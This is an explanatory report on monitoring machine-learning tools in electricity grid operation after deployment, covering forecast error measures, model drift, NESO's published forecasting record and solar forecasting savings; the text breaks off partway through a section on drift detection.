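# Monitoring AI-supported decisions in electricity grid operation after deployment

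## What does AI do in grid operation, and why is testing before deployment not enough?

The wires of an electricity grid store almost no energy, so power stations, wind farms, solar panels and batteries must supply as much electricity as customers are using at any moment. A system operator keeps supply and demand balanced. Britain's system operator is NESO. In the United States, PJM covers all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, and ERCOT manages about 90% of the demand in Texas. AI now helps system operators, the companies that run the wires and the firms that run large batteries to forecast demand, choose which plants to turn up or down, detect outages and decide when to charge a battery.

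Most of this AI is machine learning. A program learns from past records how, for example, temperature and time of day relate to demand, then applies that relation to new readings. *Data for AI in the energy system* (UK government, 2026) uses a wider definition, which covers any machine-based system that infers predictions, recommendations or decisions from its input, and notes that these systems differ in how much they continue to adapt after deployment. Even a model that never adapts can become less accurate over time, because the grid changes and no longer matches the records the model learned from. Monitoring after deployment is meant to detect this before it costs money or interrupts supply.

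### How a grid stays in balance

A grid's frequency shows how closely generation matches demand. Frequency is the number of cycles alternating current completes each second, about 50 in Britain and 60 in North America, and it is practically the same across a whole interconnected grid. NERC, which writes the reliability standards for North American grids, describes such a grid in its *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) as one large machine whose generators all turn in step. When the generators supply more power than customers use, the machine speeds up and frequency rises. When they supply less, it slows and frequency falls. Small mismatches occur constantly, so frequency is always changing slightly. In *What is frequency?*, NESO says it must keep frequency within 0.5 hertz (Hz) of 50 Hz and aims to stay within 0.2 Hz in normal conditions.

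Several layers of correction keep grid frequency stable, and the quickest are automatic. When frequency drops, motors slow down and draw less power, and devices called governors increase generators' output. Plants and batteries that sell frequency response to NESO also react, the fastest within half a second. NESO's *Frequency response services* also lists a service that responds within ten seconds and can run for an hour. The next layer is reserve, the capacity a system operator holds ready to cover forecast errors and sudden failures. In Britain, a control-room operator dispatches reserve manually, as NESO explains in *An Introduction to Electricity System Operability* (2026).

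Most of the work comes earlier. A day or more ahead, the system operator forecasts demand and the output of wind and solar, and checks that enough other plants will be available. In Britain, generators and suppliers trade with each other until one hour before delivery. At that point, called gate closure, their declared output and consumption become final and NESO takes over. It adjusts them through a market called the Balancing Mechanism, where it accepts offers (to generate more or use less) and bids (to generate less or use more). The UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026) reports that the number of balancing instructions from NESO's control room rose tenfold between December 2023 and June 2025, to over 200,000.

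Planners have to cover net load, which is demand minus wind and solar output. In an invented example, a region has a peak demand of 10,000 MW. At 14:00 on a sunny April day, demand is 7,000 MW, solar panels supply 2,500 MW and wind farms supply 1,000 MW, so net load is 3,500 MW. By 20:00, demand has reached 8,000 MW, the sun has set and wind output is unchanged, so net load is 7,000 MW. The other sources have to double their output in six hours, although demand has risen by only a seventh. Forecast errors are also a larger share of net load than of demand. If the solar forecast for 14:00 is wrong by a tenth, the error is 250 MW, which is under 4% of demand but about 7% of net load.

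The region's system operator holds 1,200 MW of reserve, with 800 MW to cover the sudden loss of its largest power station and 400 MW to cover forecast error. Reserve costs money even when unused, so better forecasts save money by reducing the amount held for forecast error. In Britain, the start-up Open Climate Fix combined weather forecasts, satellite images and live solar readings and halved NESO's solar forecasting errors, saving £30 million a year in reserve costs, according to a government-commissioned review cited in Xinhua's *Britain looks to AI to advance clean energy transition* (2026).

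### The four uses

Forecasting is the oldest and simplest of the four uses. For anyone monitoring them, the uses differ mainly in how soon ground truth becomes available, meaning the measured outcome against which people can judge an AI output.

| Use | Input | Output | Who or what acts on it | When ground truth arrives | What an error costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand forecasting | Past demand, weather forecasts, calendar | Expected MW for each interval, from minutes to a week ahead | Planners, control-room staff, scheduling software | Within minutes or hours for the whole grid; later for individual customers | Too low: scarce reserve and expensive late purchases. Too high: payment for idle plant |
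| Balancing | Forecasts, prices, plant limits, state of the network | Which plants and batteries to turn up or down | An operator who approves, or software that sends the instruction | Effect on frequency in seconds; whether a cheaper choice existed, only from a later re-run | Higher bills, overloaded lines, in the worst case disconnected customers |
| Outage detection | Smart-meter signals, line sensors, customer calls, weather | A probable fault and its place | A dispatcher who sends a crew, or switches that reroute power | Hours, when a crew confirms the fault; for a missed fault, perhaps never | Miss: a longer outage. False alarm: a wasted trip |
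| Battery dispatch | Prices, net load forecast, state of charge | Charge, discharge or wait, and at what power | The battery's control software | Power output in seconds; stored energy less certainly | Lost income, extra wear, or missing power when the grid needs it |

A demand forecast is checked against actual demand every few minutes for as long as it is in use. The other three uses are harder to check. In balancing, nobody can observe what would have happened if the operator had called on a different plant, so a costly choice can look like a good one.

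Batteries pose their own difficulty because their state of charge (the energy held, as a share of capacity) is an estimate. Suppose the invented region has a 100 MW battery that can hold 200 MWh. At a reported 80% it should run at full power for 96 minutes, but if the true figure is 50%, it stops after an hour. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes a tool that forecasts the state of charge for each battery and for the system as a whole. The tool updates hourly and forecasts two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps. It averages the results of several models, and a separate neural network adds a forecast for some extreme weather. Errors in these estimates matter more as battery capacity grows. Britain had 7.3 GW of grid-scale batteries by June 2026, according to techUK's *Government, NESO, Ofgem publish Clean Flexibility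 Roadmap Update*.

The International Energy Agency estimates that AI fault detection could shorten outages by 30 to 50%, a figure the UK government repeats in *Data for AI in the energy system*. However, *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes a less encouraging experiment with a tool that picked out unusual patterns in electricity use. Staff could watch the anomalies move across the map with a storm, but they could not use this information because PJM does not see individual customers' meters and the patterns did not show what to do. PJM dropped the project.

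### How much the operator relies on the AI

The same model can affect grid equipment more or less directly, depending on how operators use it. At the lowest level of reliance, **AI advises** by supplying a forecast or a warning, and a person decides what to do. ERCOT's battery forecasts work this way, giving staff one more display to consult when they look into a problem.

At the next level, **AI proposes an action that a person approves**. PJM successfully tested a method for choosing which customers to disconnect in an emergency. But Walter and colleagues report that an internal discussion suggested an operator would still have to verify each plan before PJM sent it to a network company.

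At the highest level, **AI acts automatically within limits** that people set, and people monitor what it does. Grids have long used automatic controls such as governors, which follow fixed rules that an engineer can write down. An AI controller instead follows a relation it learned from data, so its response to an unfamiliar situation is much harder to predict. Lucy Yu, the UK government's AI Champion for Clean Energy, expects some grid functions to run this way eventually, but her *Interim AI Adoption Plan* (2026) calls such autonomy "neither mature nor commonplace anywhere in the world today".

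Safety at this level depends heavily on the limits. Suppose the invented region has 600 MW of batteries under one automatic controller, and a fault makes them charge at full power when they should discharge. The system operator expected to gain 600 MW and instead loses 600 MW, a gap of 1,200 MW, which is its entire reserve. If the limits let the fleet change by no more than 100 MW a minute, staff have 12 minutes to notice the fault and stop it.

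How much people rely on a model depends on how they use it, and this can change while the model stays the same. A price forecast on a trader's screen is advice, but the same forecast controls equipment once it is wired to a battery. Reliance can also grow when people still formally approve each decision, because someone with 200,000 instructions to approve may have little time to question any of them.

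### How widely operators use AI

Nobody publishes a full count of AI uses in grid operation. The broadest recent British evidence comes from Yu, who held four roundtables and over 40 interviews and ran two surveys, one of technology providers and research organisations and one of utilities and network organisations. The surveys drew around 80 submissions. Respondents most often described AI that helps to control the grid, maintain equipment, plan the network and run markets. Yu concluded that the application of AI "remains partial rather than systemic". She found that promising tools often stay in trials, partly because a single company bears the cost and risk while the benefit spreads across the system. Uncertainty about how to test, validate and monitor AI over time also slows adoption. Her interim plan is better evidence of what organisations use AI for than of how many use it, because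 it does not say how many organisations reported each use and one survey went only to suppliers and researchers.

US figures are higher, but they come from companies with a commercial interest in AI. In National Grid Partners' *2026 Utility Innovation Survey* (2026), 78% of US utility innovation leaders reported that they were deploying at least one AI application to manage demand for new grid connections. National Grid Partners invests in AI start-ups, and innovation leaders are hardly a neutral sample. The survey also found that 84% of the organisations need over a year to get from pilot to full rollout, up from 66% in 2024, which is perhaps more believable because it is less flattering. *Utilities in the AI era*, published by IBM, which sells AI systems, reports that more than two in five utilities use AI in outage management and more than two in five use it in demand management.

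Regulators have begun asking how utilities use AI. In September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report on their AI twice a year, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). Utilities there already use AI for inspections and outage modelling. A month later, Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, petitioned for a review. His office knows that the state's utilities use AI, but the extent is not public, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026).

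### Why a system that passed its tests can fail later

Testing before deployment evaluates a model on past data or in a simulation based on what people knew of the past. The results hold as long as conditions resemble those in the test. Engineers call the later loss of accuracy model drift. It can occur when the data a model receives changes, or when the relationship between that data and the outcome changes.

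The clearest recorded example of conditions changing after testing is the drop in customer demand during the COVID-19 restrictions. Walter and colleagues report that weekday peak demand in PJM's area fell by 10.4% on average between March and May 2020. In the invented region, the same percentage fall from the 10,000 MW peak would be 1,040 MW, more than its largest power station produces. Tests on data from 2019 could not have shown how a forecasting model would perform under these conditions. Most changes are slower, such as data centres opening, households buying electric cars, coal plants closing, or a run of hot summers pushing temperatures beyond the range in the training data. ERCOT believes that models for such a fast-changing grid need continuous tuning.

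Faulty inputs can do the same damage while the grid behaves normally. ERCOT traced most of the pricing anomalies in its real-time market to wrong input data in the program that decides which plants run. It was checking with fixed rules at the time, and some of the problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. That program is conventional software, but an AI model using the same data would take in the same errors. Data and software can also change after deployment. PJM built an AI tool to spot odd bidding in one of its financial markets, and when the market's data changed in basic ways, the tool's displays became inaccurate or stopped working. In its *Vision*, the UK government suggests that a routine model update might slightly shift how batteries operate across a region, and that a long series of such updates could add up to a large change that nobody decided on.

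Test data may not include rare events. If an event has a one-in-ten chance of happening in any year, three years of data have only a 27% chance of including it. The event may also be one that nobody designed for. PJM's procedures for disconnecting customers are typically designed for one failure that overloads one part of the network. During a derecho (a long, fast-moving windstorm) in 2022, PJM faced 16 transmission lines or other items out of service, 10 further failures to guard against and several overloads at once. Simulation can fill some of the gap, and Yu proposes training AI on extreme cases such as the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, but people can only simulate disasters they have thought of.

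The last reason applies only to AI whose output people or machines act on, because their actions can change what the AI predicted. Large customers in Texas pay for the transmission network according to their use at four summer peaks, so they try to predict those peaks and switch off. If a forecast of a high peak at 17:00 leads enough of them to switch off, the peak doesn't happen. The forecast then looks wrong, although it was right about what would have happened without it. Batteries can cause the same effect faster. Suppose several firms in the invented region, with 600 MW of batteries between them, use similar models that all predict the highest price at 18:00. All the batteries discharge at 18:00, net load drops by 600 MW, and the real shortage comes at 19:30, when the batteries are empty. A test on records from when the region had 50 MW of batteries would not have shown this, and each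 firm's model could have legitimately passed it. The *Vision* describes a similar risk of price anomalies when hundreds of AI agents respond to one signal.

### Testing, monitoring and periodic review

Three kinds of check address these problems. **Testing** takes place before an AI output affects operation, so that staff can judge whether the system is good enough to use. They try it on past data that it has not seen and compare it with a baseline, a simple or established method that it should outperform. They often finish with shadow running, in which the model works on live data but its output is not used to operate the grid. **Monitoring** continues for as long as the system is in use. Staff check inputs as they arrive, and outputs once ground truth is known, to see whether the system still works as it did in the tests. If it does not, they can switch to a fallback, a simpler method or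 manual procedure kept for this purpose. **Periodic review** takes place at set dates or after an incident. Reviewers consider whether the system should still be used at all and whether the monitoring covers the right things.

Suppose the invented region's demand forecast missed by 120 MW on average in its tests, as often too high as too low, with occasional misses of 300 MW. A year later a data centre opens and draws a steady 150 MW that the model does not account for. Few individual errors look unusual, because the tests included misses just as large. Over a fortnight, though, monitoring shows that the forecast is now usually too low, an error that statisticians call bias. A review would then consider whether to retrain the model, add 150 MW by hand or look for a different model, and why nobody told the forecasting team about the data centre.

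Evaluating and maintaining a model after deployment takes staff. Walter and colleagues found that when a model's performance declines gradually, it is hard to tell when to retrain it or fall back on another method, and that alarms help only if someone is free to deal with them. At PJM, a volunteer team used machine learning to forecast the flow of power between PJM and its neighbours. The model did exceptionally well on some of the connections, and the team planned to put it into use. But PJM had no dedicated staff to evaluate and maintain it, so it ended the project.

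## How do operators measure whether a forecast is still accurate?

Staff who check a demand forecast start from its error, which is the forecast minus actual demand. A single error proves little, because every forecast misses by something, so they collect errors over weeks or months and reduce them to averages. A forecast can do well on all the usual averages and still fail in the hour when the control room most needs it. Here are four hours from a winter evening in the invented region:

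| Hour | Actual demand (MW) | Forecast (MW) | Error (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17:00 | 8,000 | 8,100 | +100 |
| 18:00 | 9,000 | 9,100 | +100 |
| 19:00 | 10,000 | 9,600 | −400 |
| 20:00 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 0 |

### The common averages

The mean error keeps the plus and minus signs:

$$\text{mean error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(f_t - y_t)$$

Here $f_t$ is the forecast for hour $t$, $y_t$ is actual demand in that hour and $n$ is the number of hours. The four errors add up to −200 MW, so the mean error is −50 MW. The mean error is the usual measure of statistical bias, and a negative value means the forecasts are too low on average. Because errors in opposite directions cancel, a forecast that is 1,000 MW too high every morning and 1,000 MW too low every evening can have a mean error of zero.

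Bias also takes time to detect, which is why the region's staff needed two weeks of errors to notice the new data centre's 150 MW. Suppose daily errors normally have a standard deviation of 150 MW and are independent of each other. The average of two days' errors then has a standard deviation of about 106 MW, so an average error of 150 MW could easily be chance. Over 14 days the standard deviation of the average falls to about 40 MW, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Half-hourly readings shorten the wait less than their number suggests, because a forecast that is low at 17:00 is usually low at 17:30 too.

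The mean absolute error ignores the signs, so errors cannot cancel:

$$\text{mean absolute error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\lvert f_t - y_t\rvert$$

The mean absolute error in the example is 150 MW. This measure is easy to understand and uses the same unit as reserve, but it doesn't show whether forecasts tend to be too high or too low. Four misses of 150 MW also give the same result as one miss of 600 MW and three perfect hours. The mean absolute error can even rise when staff correct a bias. Adding 50 MW to every forecast in the table brings the mean error to zero but raises the mean absolute error to 175 MW, because only one of the four forecasts was too low.

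To compare grids of different sizes, analysts divide each error by actual demand before averaging:

$$\text{mean absolute percentage error} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{\lvert f_t - y_t\rvert}{y_t}$$

The percentage error here is about 1.6%, which sounds excellent. The same miss in megawatts is a larger percentage error when demand is low, although the operator needs just as many megawatts to cover it. The measure becomes unusable when metered demand approaches zero, as it can at noon in a district with many solar panels.

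The root mean squared error gives more weight to large misses, by squaring the errors before averaging and then taking the square root:

$$\text{root mean squared error} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(f_t - y_t)^2}$$

The root mean squared error is about 212 MW. This measure is never below the mean absolute error, and a wide gap between the two suggests that a few large misses account for much of the total error. A faulty meter can also produce apparent misses. If one had recorded zero demand at 20:00, the root mean squared error would have jumped to about 4,500 MW, so staff need to check the readings before they blame the model.

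None of these figures shows that the forecast missed the peak by 400 MW, which is the error that matters most for reserve because it uses up all 400 MW that the region holds against forecast error. If planners had cut this reserve to 150 MW on the basis of the mean absolute error, they would have been 250 MW short and would have had to use capacity meant for a power station failure. Anyone who sets reserve therefore needs to know the size of the rare, large shortfalls, such as the level exceeded in only one hour in a hundred. They also need to assess shortfalls separately from surpluses, because the mean absolute error and the root mean squared error give the same weight to a forecast that is 400 MW too high, which wastes money, as to one that is 400 MW too low, which uses up the margin for an accident.

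### Forecasts that give a range

Some models forecast a range of possible demand, usually as quantiles. A 95% quantile is a level that demand should stay below 95 times out of 100. Analysts score such a forecast with the pinball loss. For a quantile $\tau$ (here 0.95), a forecast level $q$ and actual demand $y$, the loss is $\tau(y-q)$ when demand is at or above the level and $(1-\tau)(q-y)$ when it is below.

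Suppose the model puts the 95% quantile for 19:00 at 10,300 MW. If demand turns out to be 10,000 MW, the pinball loss is 0.05 × 300, or 15. If demand reaches 10,500 MW, the loss is 0.95 × 200, or 190. Each megawatt of demand above the forecast adds 19 times as much to the loss as each megawatt below it, which suits an operator for whom running short is about 19 times as expensive as holding idle plant. An operator with different costs would choose a different quantile. Pinball loss averaged over many hours is good for ranking two models, but a loss of 40 is hard for control room staff to interpret on its own.

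Coverage is the share of actual values that fall inside the forecast interval, so a 90% interval should contain about 90% of them. Coverage does not measure the interval's width, so a model could score 100% by always predicting between zero and 20,000 MW. Overall coverage can also hide poor performance at certain times of day. For example, 72 misses in a 30-day month of 720 hourly forecasts give exactly 90% coverage. If all 72 occur during the three-hour evening peak, when accuracy matters most, the interval contains the actual value in only 18 of the month's 90 peak hours, or 20%.

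### Comparing a forecast with a baseline

Whether an error of 150 MW is good depends on how hard demand was to predict. Skill compares the model's error with that of a baseline over the same hours:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{error of the model}}{\text{error of the baseline}}$$

A model with an error of 150 MW has a skill of 0.5 if the baseline's error is 300 MW. A skill of zero means that the model is no more accurate than the baseline, and a negative skill means that staff would do better to use the baseline. Skill helps staff tell a failing model from a difficult month. If a heatwave raises the model's error to 240 MW and the baseline's to 480 MW, skill is still 0.5 and the weather is the likely cause. If the model's error rises to 240 MW but the baseline's stays at 300 MW, skill drops to 0.2, and staff should look for a fault in the model or its inputs. The measure's weakness is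 that almost any model has high skill against a poor enough baseline.

*A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods with a simple baseline, which repeats demand from the same hour of the last day of the same type (working day, Saturday, or Sunday/holiday). Every hour, each method made a new forecast for the next 96 hours. Most of the recent gains came from Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models.

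| Data | Period | Best method | Its error compared with the baseline | Best Transformer-based method compared with the best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole area of TransnetBW, a German transmission operator | 2015–2025 | Standard Transformer | 59.6% lower | 8.3% lower |
| 200 low-voltage lines in the same German state | April 2023–March 2025 | Standard Transformer | 42.3% lower | 6.6% lower |
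| 287 customers in Portugal | 2011–2014 | Chronos-2 | 23.3% lower | 10.7% lower |

Every method beat the baseline on all three datasets. The margin was smaller for single customers than for the whole area, because individual habits average out over millions of people but are much harder to predict one at a time. On the two German datasets, training new models every month gave lower errors than training once a year.

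A lower average error could still be luck, so they applied the Diebold–Mariano test. For each forecast, the test takes the absolute error of one model minus that of the other. It then divides the average difference, $\bar d$, by its standard error:

$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat V / n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of forecasts, and $\hat V$ is an estimate of the variance of the differences that accounts for correlation between the errors of successive forecasts. With many forecasts, two equally good models would produce a value above 1.64 about one time in 20. Hertel and colleagues averaged the errors over the 96 hours of each forecast and tested every line or customer separately.

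Chronos-2, a model that its developers trained in advance on many kinds of data, had the lowest average error for the Portuguese customers. However, the tests showed that it was significantly better than the standard Transformer for only 14% of them, while the Transformer was significantly better for 39%. Chronos-2 had the lower average error because it did particularly well on the customers who were hardest to predict. Its training data had also included the earlier part of these customers' records, so this was hardly a test on unfamiliar data. On the German low-voltage lines, the Transformer was significantly better on 46% and Chronos-2 on 20%, with no significant difference on the rest.

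The errors in the benchmark are probably lower than an operator would achieve. The researchers used weather data that nobody has when making a real forecast, and assumed that every meter reading arrives immediately, when some take hours or days. This matters less for ranking the methods, since all of them had the same advantage, but an operator should not use the benchmark's errors as a target.

### Blended forecasts and staff adjustments

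The best method in the benchmark depended on the forecast horizon, the time between making a forecast and the hour it describes. For the TransnetBW area, a decision-tree method was best one hour ahead, Chronos-2 was best from two to six hours ahead, and the standard Transformer was best at long horizons. One response is to run several models and combine them.

NERC's 2024 account of forecasting at PJM and at MISO, the system operator for much of the central United States, describes several models run in parallel, weighted blends of their outputs, staff adjustments and monitoring for anomalies. Either operator may have changed its methods since. ERCOT uses a plain average for its battery forecasts and has built a similar tool for large customers with flexible demand.

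Suppose the invented region's three models predict 9,800, 10,100 and 9,600 MW for the evening peak, and staff weight them 50%, 30% and 20%, which gives a blended forecast of 9,850 MW. If actual demand is 10,000 MW, the blend misses by 150 MW, a smaller error than two of the models made but a larger one than the third. Blending usually makes large errors rarer, because the models seldom all fail in the same way. It also makes a failing model harder to notice. If the model with a 20% weight goes wrong by 500 MW, the blend moves by only 100 MW, so staff need to keep an error record for each model as well as for the blend.

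Staff adjustments need the same care. A forecaster who knows that a factory is closed for the week may rightly subtract 200 MW from the model's forecast. If the operator stores only the adjusted forecast, it can measure the combined accuracy of the model and the forecaster, but not how the model would perform when the forecaster is away. Storing both versions also lets the operator check whether the adjustments help.

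### Why staff split the errors

Staff break errors down by hour, season, weather and forecast horizon, because a monthly average may not change when a model improves at noon but gets worse at the evening peak. These breakdowns can also help them find the cause. Errors that grow only at midday may come from solar panels, errors on the hottest days from air conditioning, and errors that grow quickly with the horizon from the weather forecast.

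Accuracy can also drop around holidays, when Chronos-2 made its largest errors for the TransnetBW area. It predicted too much demand for Good Friday 2024, possibly because the previous holiday had fallen on a weekend and barely affected demand. It predicted Ascension Day correctly but did not account for the long weekend that followed, or for the many people who take the whole week off before Christmas. When Hertel and colleagues gave it extra data on school holidays and long weekends, its mean absolute error fell to 180 MW, which was still higher than that of the neural networks they had trained on the area's own data.

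Errors can be split into only so many groups before some have too few to judge a model by. With 24 hours, four seasons and three kinds of weather, there are 288 groups, and a year of hourly data leaves an average of about 30 errors in each. Unusual combinations, such as a very hot spring evening, may have only two or three. ERCOT has suggested another use for the weather split. Machine learning would identify weather patterns that tend to bring large errors in net load forecasts and warn operators when one is coming.

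### When the meters give the wrong answer

All these measures depend on knowing what demand was, but staff often know only what the meters recorded. The two differ mainly because of rooftop solar. NESO's *Innovation in Action* (2026) explains that solar panels connect to local networks, so the national grid operator cannot see them. Some of their output never reaches any meter. UK Power Networks, which runs local networks in England, is working with Open Climate Fix to estimate this unmetered output using machine learning.

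Suppose customers in the invented region use 8,000 MW at noon and their rooftop panels supply 1,000 MW of it, so the grid's meters show 7,000 MW. If clouds cut the panels' output to 400 MW, metered demand rises to 7,600 MW even though customers are using the same amount of electricity. A forecast of 7,000 MW is then off by 600 MW, entirely because of the drop in solar output. Errors can also cancel. A forecaster who overestimates both consumption and solar output by 300 MW still gets metered demand exactly right, and the errors become visible only when the sun goes down.

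The solar output figures that forecasters use as ground truth are partly estimates. Open Climate Fix trained its models on figures from PV Live, a service whose national estimate does not equal the sum of its regional estimates. NESO's *Solar PV Nowcasting* (2026) gives this as the reason for building a separate national model instead of adding up regional forecasts.

Paying customers to use less creates a similar problem. If the invented region's operator pays for a 300 MW reduction at 18:00, a forecast of 9,500 MW that was right about normal demand will look 300 MW too high. Staff can add the 300 MW back, but they have to estimate what customers would have used without the payment. NESO makes this kind of correction when it uses its Demand Flexibility Service, which bought 1,808 MWh of reductions over ten days in July 2026. NESO's predecessor, National Grid ESO, adjusted the record for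 large customers that cut their use at expected peaks. Its *Day Ahead Half Hourly Demand Forecast Performance* warns that these estimates may change after publication, so the measured accuracy of an old forecast can change too.

The largest error measured in a forecast can depend on which record of actual demand it is compared with. Watt-Logic, a consultancy that is very critical of NESO's forecasting, calculated errors between November 2024 and December 2025 using both NESO's own demand figures and those on Britain's market reporting service. The average error was nearly the same (675 MW and 679 MW), but the largest was 4,931 MW with NESO's figures and 5,712 MW with the others.

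### NESO's published record

NESO publishes its forecast errors every month. For demand, it takes the forecast issued between 09:00 and 10:00 the day before, compares it with initial measured demand in each half-hour and reports the mean absolute error. The figures for April to July 2026 come from NESO's *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026):

| Month in 2026 | Demand error (MW) | Five-year average for that month (MW) | Wind error (% of capacity) | Five-year average for that month (%) |
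|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 754 | 732 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| May | 735 | 630 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| June | 922 | 546 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| July | 813 | 525 | 3.2 | 4.3 |

The five-year averages are context rather than targets, and they are not adjusted for how hard each month was to predict. NESO does adjust its benchmark for balancing costs to account for wind and wholesale prices. A baseline forecast for the same half-hours would allow a similar adjustment for demand and help show how much of the July error came from the weather.

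The weather was unusual. July was the second warmest on record, and on the 12th solar output reached 15.8 GW and metered demand fell to 12.9 GW. NESO names solar as the largest influence on its demand error. Its new solar models work well under clear or fully overcast skies but are still less accurate when conditions change. Computer problems during NESO's move off its former owner's systems added to the errors. The move also delayed new machine-learning demand models, which NESO expected to bring into service in the third quarter of 2026. The summer's poor results are therefore better evidence of how older tools perform in difficult conditions than of how well AI forecasts demand.

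An average error of 813 MW would be 2.6% of July's highest demand and 6.3% of its lowest. The average also gives little idea of the worst half-hour, between 17:30 and 18:00 on 1 July, when the forecast missed by 4.1 GW. But the mean absolute error was higher on 5 July, when solar errors and computer problems coincided, than on 1 July (1,601 MW against 1,401 MW). A reserve planner might worry more about 1 July, and a model developer about 5 July.

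The error was worse still in June, which NESO attributed to record heat, trouble with solar forecasts and changes in how people used electricity. In the week of 22 June, the heat left Britain with little spare capacity. Dyke reports in *Management of frequency during extreme weather (week commencing 22 June)* that NESO disconnected no customers and kept frequency within its legal limits. Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, has nevertheless required a formal analysis of the week, including NESO's decisions, as set out in its *Regulatory review of the operation and management of the electricity system*.

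Wind forecasts look much more accurate, partly because NESO divides the error by the wind farms' capacity rather than their output. This avoids dividing by a number close to zero on calm days, but it gives smaller percentages. If a 1,000 MW wind farm was forecast to produce 200 MW and produced 150 MW, the error is 5% of capacity, though the forecast was a third above actual output. NESO also leaves out wind farms that it instructed to change their output, since their production no longer depends on the wind alone. The record therefore covers only part of the fleet in any half-hour when NESO is turning wind farms down. July was also a calm month, which probably reduced the errors.

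NESO counts missed or late forecasts separately from its average error, which can't include a forecast that never arrived. In July, computer problems caused one missed or late demand forecast and four missed or late wind forecasts.

### Open Climate Fix's solar forecasts

If solar causes much of the error in demand forecasts, better solar forecasts should reduce it. Xinhua reported halved errors and a £30 million annual saving for Open Climate Fix. Both figures come from a project that NESO funded from September 2021, and both have a first-hand source, but the news reports described neither quite accurately.

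Open Climate Fix trained its first models on data from 2020 and tested them on data from 2021. For forecasts up to two hours ahead, the best national model had a mean absolute error of 233 MW, 64% lower than the 650 MW error of NESO's existing forecast. A later model reached 190 MW on the same data. The control room received a working version in December 2022. The advantage was smaller at longer horizons, with errors about 40% below those of NESO's other forecasts over the first eight hours.

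The improvement in large errors may matter more for reserve. NESO recorded errors of 1 GW on 23% of days with its older forecast and on 5% of days with the new one. Open Climate Fix's *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* (2025) announced that the tool, now called Quartz Solar, had halved "large errors". A day later, pv magazine's *AI powered solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs* (2025) reported that it had halved forecasting errors in general. The new forecast was better on every measure that NESO published, but the size of the improvement depends on the measure.

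The saving is less certain. NESO's project report estimates "up to" £30 million a year, NESO's *How solar is providing secure, clean and affordable energy to Great Britain* gives "approximately" £30 million and a possible £150 million by 2035, and Open Climate Fix says "at least" £30 million. The estimate comes from a trial on past data, in which the better forecasts allowed a separate tool to lower reserve by up to 96 MW in a half-hour. Even if reserve fell by 96 MW in every hour of the year, each megawatt would have to save about £36 per hour to reach £30 million, and a solar forecast cannot save anything at night.

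NESO's second estimate was over £40 million a year. It combined a rule of thumb that each 10 MW reduction in demand error saves around £20 million a year with a finding that Quartz Solar reduced the error by 8%. But 8% of a 600 MW error is 48 MW, which would be worth £96 million a year under that rule. The rule is evidently too rough to establish how much Quartz Solar saves.

The project had promised to measure the change in balancing costs, but neither estimate is a measurement. A saving of this size would be hard to see in the accounts. Balancing cost £302 million in July 2026, £45 million more than NESO's benchmark, so the unexplained difference in one month was larger than the saving claimed for a year. Ofgem's *End-scheme assessment of NESO’s BP3 performance* (2026) found limited evidence to fully support NESO's balancing savings in the year to March 2026, though it judged those savings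 as a whole, not Quartz Solar's alone. NESO could get a better figure by running the old solar forecast alongside the new one, without using it for decisions, and comparing the cost of the reserve it would have needed with each in the same half-hours.

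## How is drift detected?

NESO's large errors in the summer of 2026 could reflect an unusual season or a lasting change in British demand, and a monthly average cannot show which. Drift detectors are statistical tests for lasting change. Some compare the data a model receives now with its training data. Others track the forecast errors and raise an alarm when these stay high, or stay on one side of zero, for longer than chance would explain.

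### Types of drift

Let $X$ stand for everything a demand model receives, such as temperature, hour and day of the week, and let $Y$ stand for the demand that follows. How often each combination occurs depends on two things, how common the inputs are and what demand they lead to:

$$P(X, Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$$

Data drift is a change in the distribution of the inputs, $P(X)$. If the highest temperature in the training data was 33 °C and a heatwave reaches 38 °C, the inputs have drifted, but the forecast becomes less accurate only if the relation the model learned no longer holds at 38 °C. Concept drift is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, so the same inputs lead to different demand. For example, *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Chen, Yang and Zhang, 2020) compares demand in Boston on 20 March 2019 and 20 March 2020, two weekdays with similar weather.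 Demand had two pronounced peaks in 2019 but was fairly flat in 2020, days after stay-at-home orders began, with one small peak in the early evening. A model using only weather and calendar data would have predicted much the same curve for both days.

Authors use these terms differently. The survey *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) uses "concept drift" for both data drift and concept drift, and distinguishes real from virtual drift. Which kind of drift a change counts as also depends on the model's inputs. As rooftop solar grows, metered demand at noon on sunny days falls. This is concept drift for a model that receives only the weather. For a model that also receives the installed solar capacity, it is data drift, and the model may handle it well.

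Drift also differs in speed:

| Pattern | Grid example | Typical effect on the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | A lockdown, or a new data centre that starts at full power | They jump to a new level within days |
| Gradual | Growth of rooftop solar or electric vehicles | A bias grows by a few megawatts a month, at midday for solar and often overnight for vehicles |
| Recurring | The seasons | The same errors return every year |

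A detector that compares July with April may raise an alarm over seasonal changes, even if the model was trained on several full years of data that include them.

### Comparing the inputs

The population stability index is the simplest way to compare inputs. Staff sort an input into bands and compare each band's share of the training data, $q_i$, with its share of recent data, $p_i$:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

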